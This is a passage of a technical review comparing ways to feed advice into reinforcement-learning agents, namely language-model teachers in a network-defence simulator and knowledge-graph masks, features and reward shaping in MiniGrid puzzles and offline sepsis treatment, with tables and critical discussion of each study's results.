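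Even so, the distribution worked much better than the single action. After the teacher was withdrawn, agents trained with the distribution scored about 68 on average, compared with 59 for agents trained on single recommendations. On the original scale, these scores correspond to penalties of about 31 and 55 points. The agents trained with the distribution also started with a score of about 55, while those without a teacher started at about 25. The unguided agents caught up at about episode 4,800, so the teacher saved roughly 4,500 episodes.

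A further test in the thesis supports uncertainty as the explanation. The model's top action typically had a probability of about 25%. Tholl also tried a sharpened version of the distribution that raised this to about 61%. Agents trained with the sharpened version were less stable and at times did worse than agents without a teacher.

The model took about 3.7 seconds per answer on a high-end graphics processor. Guiding the agent for 64 episodes takes up to 2,048 answers, or about two hours, though the program reused stored answers for situations it had seen before. The 4,500 saved episodes contain 144,000 steps, so the teacher saves time only if the agent needs more than about 0.05 seconds per step, including its updates.

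Tholl repeated the single-action experiment on nine smaller networks with 4 to 12 hosts. The agents again matched the language model quickly and later performed about as well as agents without a teacher. All nine networks used the same simulator with nearly the same attacker, so the results are little evidence of how the method would work on other tasks. Tholl did not test the distribution on these smaller networks.

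### When the teacher is better than the agent can become

In the experiments described so far, the agents could outperform their teacher. Tholl also wrote a stricter prompt with step-by-step instructions and explicit rules, such as never restoring a host without suspicious files or processes. With this prompt, the language model played far better. Agents without a teacher did not reach its level in 10,000 episodes, and even in 50,000 episodes their average rose above it only temporarily.

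Withdrawing the guidance did much more damage in this case. Tholl gave the agents full guidance for 240 episodes, then reduced it to zero over the next 80. Their scores fell until, at about episode 1,200, they were no better than those of unguided agents. The critic's predictions got worse during the transition, as one would expect if it had been trained only on the teacher's states.

Tholl tried seven remedies. Some targeted the critic, such as training it more during the transition or starting with one already trained for 10,000 episodes. Others delayed or slowed the withdrawal. None prevented the drop, although slower withdrawal made it less steep. Freezing the critic after the transition gave the worst result. Even a well-trained critic did not help, so a poor critic cannot be the whole explanation. Training on the full distribution reduced the damage here too, and those agents stayed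 slightly ahead of the unguided ones until about episode 4,800.

Another experiment shows that the agents could learn the teacher's policy. Tholl trained a network of about 65,000 parameters with the loss term alone, without a mask, and stopped all learning after 240 episodes. The network then played almost as well as the language model without consulting it again. When an identical agent went on learning from the environment's rewards, its score fell, so with a teacher this good the best option was to copy it and then stop learning.

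## The same facts through three routes: what happens when the knowledge is wrong

The cyber-defence experiments varied the route but did not control the advisor's mistakes. Syed varied both the route and the mistakes, using a knowledge graph generated by a program so that any fact in it can be removed or falsified.

The tasks come from MiniGrid, the family of small grid puzzles that includes Door Key. Three facts in the graph, which Syed calls critical, matter for solving them: the agent can pick up keys, keys open doors, and doors block the way to the goal. The rest of the graph describes other objects, colours and states. A PPO agent trained for 120,000 steps received the facts by one of three routes.

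- **Features.** The observation gains a few extra numbers, such as whether the agent holds a key and whether an open door is in view.
- **Hard mask.** The mask can disable two of the seven actions, picking up and toggling (which opens doors), depending on the object in front of the agent.
- **Shaping.** The potential is 0.5 × (1 for holding the key + 2 for having an open door in view + 1 for having the goal in view), and 0 when the episode ends.

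The program includes each feature and each term of the potential only if the graph contains the matching fact.

Syed reports two scores, the area under the learning curve (AUC) and the solve rate. The AUC is in effect the average reward over training, so an agent that earns nothing in the first half and 0.9 in the second scores 0.45. The solve rate is the share of runs that end up reaching the goal. Two agents can have the same solve rate while one learns much faster, and only the AUC shows this. The number of runs differs between Syed's experiments, so scores are comparable only within each one.

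### Correct facts

The largest experiment used the smallest version of Door Key, with 30 runs per condition.

| Route | AUC, correct graph | AUC, shuffled graph | Runs solved, correct graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 0.39 | – | 21 of 30 |
| Features | 0.43 | no clear change | – |
| Shaping | 0.65 | 0.45 | 29 of 30 |
| Hard mask | 0.69 | 0.34 | 26 of 30 |

The shuffled graph is a control with as many facts as the original, but with their subjects and objects paired at random, so "keys open doors" might become "keys open balls". If any extra reward or restriction were enough to help, the shuffled graph would help too. Shaping and masking both lost most of their benefit with the shuffled graph, and Syed concludes that the benefit comes from the graph's structure.

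This conclusion is too strong for shaping. When shuffling destroys a critical fact, the program drops the matching term from the potential, so the agent with the shuffled graph received less shaping rather than the same amount of meaningless shaping. To rule out the possibility that any frequent reward would help, Syed would have had to give the same amount of reward for irrelevant events.

The benefit also depended on the task. The next table gives the AUC on six tasks, with ten runs per condition.

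| Task | No graph | Features | Shaping | Hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Lava Gap | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Door Key, 5×5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Door Key, 6×6 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Unlock | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Key Corridor | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The first two tasks have no keys or doors, and the graph made little difference there. In the last three, the unaided agent learned almost nothing, while the mask and the potential let some runs succeed.

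### Missing and false facts

In the next experiment, Syed kept between zero and three of the critical facts and left the rest of the graph unchanged. In a second set of conditions, the program made the kept facts false by replacing the last part of each with a random wrong entity, as in "keys open green". The unaided agent's AUC was 0.39 over 15 runs. Syed also counted which actions the mask would have disabled for an agent acting at random. An essential action here means picking up the key when it is in front of the agent, or opening the door with the key in hand.

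| Critical facts in the graph | AUC, shaping | AUC, hard mask | Actions disabled | Essential actions disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, correct | 0.66 | 0.75 | 26.2% | 0% |
| Two, correct | 0.52 | 0.34 | 21.9% | 28.6% |
| One, correct | 0.53 | 0.27 | 17.8% | 53.3% |
| None | 0.36 | 0.00 | 14.3% | 81.6% |
| Three, false | 0.42 | 0.00 | 13.4% | 81.6% |

Masked agents did worse with two correct facts out of three than with no graph. When the facts were false, no masked agent solved the task, whether the graph held one, two or three of them. Worse graphs disabled fewer actions overall, so the harm came from disabling the wrong ones. Agents trained with reward shaping did better as the graph became more complete, and performed at about the unaided level when the facts were false. Performance with the added input features did not vary consistently with the graph's completeness or correctness.

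### Why a graph without the critical facts still blocks the key

The 81.6% in the row with no critical facts seems to contradict how Syed's mask works. The mask disables an action only if the graph contains some knowledge about that kind of action but does not list the object in front of the agent. If the graph contains nothing about picking things up, the agent is allowed to try to pick up anything, so a graph without facts should block nothing.

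Only the three critical facts are gone, and the likely explanation is that the graph still lists other things the agent can pick up, such as balls. Because the key is missing from a list that still exists, the mask disables picking it up. Door Key contains no balls, so the mask would disable picking up at every step. That is one action in seven, or 14.3%, which matches the share in the table. The graph seems to have no other facts about opening, so the mask still allows opening the door. If this explanation is right, 81.6% is the share of essential actions that consist of picking up the key.

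The other rows fit as well. If the program chooses at random which critical facts to keep, a graph with two of them lacks the pickup fact one time in three, and a graph with one lacks it two times in three. On average, the mask should then disable 27.2% and 54.4% of essential actions, close to the measured 28.6% and 53.3%. As facts disappeared, the hard mask probably made the task impossible in some runs and left it solvable in others, where the graph still included the key, rather than getting gradually worse in every run. The AUC averages over both kinds of run.

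This also changes what the result with false facts means. Each false fact replaced a true one, so every such graph lacked the fact that the agent can pick up keys. The mask would also have failed if the program had just deleted that fact. Adding a false fact to an otherwise complete graph, such as "the agent can pick up walls", would only have allowed one more useless action. The danger in this design is treating an incomplete list as complete. A designer can avoid this by disabling only actions that the graph explicitly describes as impossible, although such a mask would remove fewer useless actions. Syed acknowledges that other masking rules may be less brittle.

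### A softer mask

Syed also tried a soft mask, which only penalises an action's logit. The table gives solve rates in Door Key over ten runs.

| Critical facts in the graph | Hard mask | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| One, correct | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Two, correct | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Three, correct | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Three, false | 0.00 | 0.10 |

A share of ten runs cannot be 0.47, so these figures are probably average success rates at the end of training.

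The soft mask did better than the hard mask with one or two facts but worse with all three, where its AUC was 0.52 against 0.77. It hardly helped when the facts were false, because although the agent could still pick up the key, the penalty made it do so too rarely to learn from it. Syed describes the penalty as a dial between the two kinds of mask, but tested only one setting. The comparison also had no unaided agent, so we can't tell whether a soft mask with two facts is better than no mask.

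### Is shaping safe with false facts?

Syed's advice is to prefer shaping when the graph may be wrong, because potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. This guarantee holds in MiniGrid even though the potential depends on what the agent sees and not on the full state. The full state determines what the agent sees, so a potential computed from the view is also a potential over states, and Syed's caution that this dependence might weaken the guarantee is unnecessary.

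The experiment is a weaker test than it appears, because the false facts switched the shaping off instead of making it reward the wrong behavior. If the graph contains "keys open green" instead of "keys open doors", the program finds no match and drops the door term. It never rewards the agent for bringing keys to green things, so the agent should score about the same as the unaided one. A potential that did reward the wrong behavior could do worse, as the straight-line potential did in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task.

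### The learner that shaping did not help

Correct shaping can fail too. Syed repeated the experiment with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for each action in each distinct observation. The mask raised this agent's AUC from 0.26 to 0.38, but shaping lowered it to 0.13. Syed then varied the scale of the potential, which had been 0.5 for PPO, and ran each setting five times.

| Scale | Solve rate | AUC |
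|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

At a scale of 0.1, the agent earned as much reward during training as the unaided agent but could not solve the task at the end. It probably reached the goal during training mostly by chance. Its share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first 60% of training, and it had not learned enough by then to solve the task.

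Syed's explanation is that the frequent extra rewards vary too much for a tabular agent to handle, whereas PPO averages over batches of experience. Wiewiora's equivalence makes this doubtful, because the same agent would fail in the same way without any extra rewards if its value estimates started at the potential, so the cause must lie in the starting values. The equivalence holds only if the learning update treats a time-out as the end of the episode, as the potential does.

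One fault in those values is that they can be too large. To step onto the goal, the agent must have it in view, and it normally still holds the key, so at a scale of 0.5 the potential is at least 1. The potential drops to 0 at the goal, while the reward for success is less than 1 because Farama Foundation's formula subtracts up to 0.9 for the time taken. The reward and the shaping term for the last step therefore add up to a negative number, and a first success makes the agent less likely to repeat it. Müller and Kudenko's condition that potentials stay below the reward for the goal rules this out, but it cannot explain the failure at 0.1, where the potential is at most 0.4.

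Another fault occurs at every scale. The agent sees only what is ahead of it, so the open door usually drops out of view as the agent walks through, and the potential loses its largest term. Suppose an agent holding the key sees the open door, walks through, and then sees the goal instead. At a scale of 0.1, the potential falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.102 for walking through, compared with −0.003 for standing still. A larger scale multiplies both numbers by the same factor. The reward for the goal eventually makes up for the loss, but a table that updates one step at a time needs many successes to pass that reward back to the door. PPO here evaluated each action using rewards over many steps, so the goal could outweigh the penalty sooner. Syed did not test this explanation, and it may not be the only cause.

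A potential that records progress avoids the second fault. *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023) starts from a plan, such as fetching the green key, opening the green door, fetching the blue key and so on. The potential depends on the latest step of the plan that the agent has completed, so it does not fall when the agent looks away. The paper scales the potential so that it never exceeds the reward for the goal.

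The plans could leave out necessary steps, include useless ones, put steps in the wrong order or fail to specify which key fits. An earlier study had found plan-based reward shaping unreliable when the plans were faulty. Müller and colleagues attribute that result to how the study implemented the potential function. With a correct implementation, shaping did as well as a method designed for faulty plans.

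Long plans caused a separate difficulty. If each completed step adds the same amount to the potential, the agent pays more and more for time spent looking for the next step, while the reward for finding it shrinks. Müller and colleagues calculate how many steps the agent can take after completing part of the plan before its total extra reward turns negative:

n = log(Φ_old / Φ_new) / log γ − 1

With γ at 0.99, n is 68 steps when the potential doubles, as it does between the first and second steps of the plan, but only 9 between the ninth and tenth. Multiplying the potential by a constant at each step instead makes n the same throughout, and this change let agents use plans of any length.

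The scaling experiment shows that an agent can fail to find the best policy even when the invariance theorem guarantees that shaping leaves that policy unchanged. The best policy was the same at all six scales, but the agent found it about half the time at one scale and almost never at the other five. Syed also tried a deep Q-network as a third learner, but it was too unstable to be informative and failed on most runs even in the empty room.

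### Richer inputs from the graph

The features may have failed because they only repeated what the agent could already see. Syed therefore tested a graph encoder, a neural network that turns each entity in the graph into a short list of numbers calculated from the entities linked to it. The agent receives the numbers for the objects it can currently see.

In the 5×5 Door Key task, with ten runs per condition, the AUC was 0.37 both without a graph and with the simple features. An encoder with fixed random weights raised it to 0.48, and one trained with the policy raised it to 0.585. Shuffling the graph lowered the trained encoder's AUC to 0.39, so the agent seems to have used the facts. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and in the 6×6 version the trained encoder scored 0.01, the same as without a graph.

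Ludlow (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, got better results from added inputs. At every step, the system merges a graph of general facts about the task with a graph of the objects currently around the agent. A network with memory turns the merged graph into extra inputs. Across four environments, including MiniGrid, agents with these inputs either learned up to about three times as fast or reached a higher score in the same time. They kept their advantage when half the entities were missing from the graph.

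Two differences from Syed's features may explain this. In some environments, Ludlow's program builds the second graph from the simulator's state, so the graph can include things the agent doesn't see. This could raise the best return. The network's memory could also help in mazes where the agent loses sight of things. The test with missing entities resembles Syed's test with missing facts and suggests that an added input tolerates gaps better than a hard mask. It does not show how the agents would cope with false facts.

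### A null result on sepsis treatment

Syed also applied two of the routes to medical records to see whether the pattern holds outside grid puzzles. The data covered 16,912 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the agent chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. Its reward is 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies.

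The agent could not try out treatments on patients, so it learned offline, from recorded decisions alone. A second program then used the same records to estimate how well the learned policy would do. The knowledge graph contained 59 medical concepts and 736 relations from a standard medical vocabulary.

| Route | Estimated return over five runs |
|---|---|
| No graph | 8.83 ± 0.29 |
| Features | 8.79 ± 0.27 |
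| Shaping | 8.87 ± 0.28 |

The differences are far smaller than the uncertainty. A single early run had suggested that shaping helped and features hurt, but both effects disappeared with more runs. Survival and death differ by 30 points, so an uncertainty of 0.28 corresponds to about one percentage point of mortality, ignoring discounting. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect that doctors would care about.

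Syed blames gaps in the graph. Two of the five concepts the routes relied on, lack of oxygen in the tissues and organ dysfunction, had no relations, so they contributed nothing. That is plausible, but a complete graph might not have helped much. Shaping mainly guides an agent towards experience it would otherwise miss, and an offline agent cannot gather new experience. The features repeated measurements the agent already had. Syed did not test a mask, because deciding which treatments to rule out would have been a large medical project of its own.

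### Why bonuses did nothing for the network defender

In both sets of experiments, simple added inputs made no clear difference and masks helped at first. But Tholl and colleagues saw no effect from reward bonuses, while reward shaping was one of Syed's two best routes. Martinez and colleagues did find a benefit from bonuses, in a task much like the one Tholl and colleagues used.

| | Syed | Tholl and colleagues | Martinez and colleagues |
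|---|---|---|---|
| Task's own reward | only on success | frequent | frequent |
| Advisor supplies | three facts | one action for each state | one action for each host |
| Extra reward | potential of up to 2 | up to 2.5 for agreeing | up to 0.01 for agreeing |
| Training steps | 120,000 | 16,000 | 300,000 |
| Effect of the extra reward | faster learning with PPO | none visible | faster learning |

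The most important difference is probably how often the task itself gives reward. In Door Key, an unaided agent gets no signal until it happens to reach the goal, so a reward for picking up the key gives it new information. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* notes that the cyber-defence simulator gives frequent feedback. An agent there learns from the first episode which situations are bad.

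The results for the potentials that Martinez and colleagues tested support this. The task's reward already penalises compromised hosts according to their importance, so a potential based on the same information mostly repeated that penalty. After 300,000 steps, the best of three scales did worse than no shaping in three of four settings. Against the searching attack on the first network, it scored −93.8 after 100,000 steps, compared with −36.8 without shaping, though it had overtaken by the end. These potentials were also never positive, and Müller and Kudenko show that a negative potential can reward an agent when nothing improves. Here, it could reward the agent for leaving a compromised host alone.

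An agent also has to receive an extra reward before it can learn from it. Syed's potential rewards the agent for holding the key, however it picked it up, and the agent has only seven actions to try. Tholl and colleagues give their bonus for choosing the recommended action, which an untrained agent does about once in 78 steps. Martinez and colleagues gave much smaller bonuses for a similar kind of agreement, but their agents had far longer to collect them.

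The two kinds of advice also differ in how widely they apply. A fact such as "keys open doors" holds in every episode, but a recommended action that is correct in one situation may be wrong in the next, so the agent has to learn when to follow it. Syed had also already worked out what the fact implies, by deciding that an open door is worth twice as much as a key. The graph only switches these hand-written terms on and off, so part of the success of shaping in the grid puzzles is due to Syed's choices rather than the graph.

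The masks differ more than their results suggest. The mask in Tholl and colleagues' best-known version allowed only one action, and scores dropped when it was removed. Syed's mask leaves at least five actions available, and the comparison never removes it, so its high scores come from agents that still had the mask.

None of these studies tested the same advice both as a potential and as a bonus for agreeing, in both a task with rare rewards and one with frequent rewards. Until someone does, how much each of these differences contributes remains a matter of judgement.
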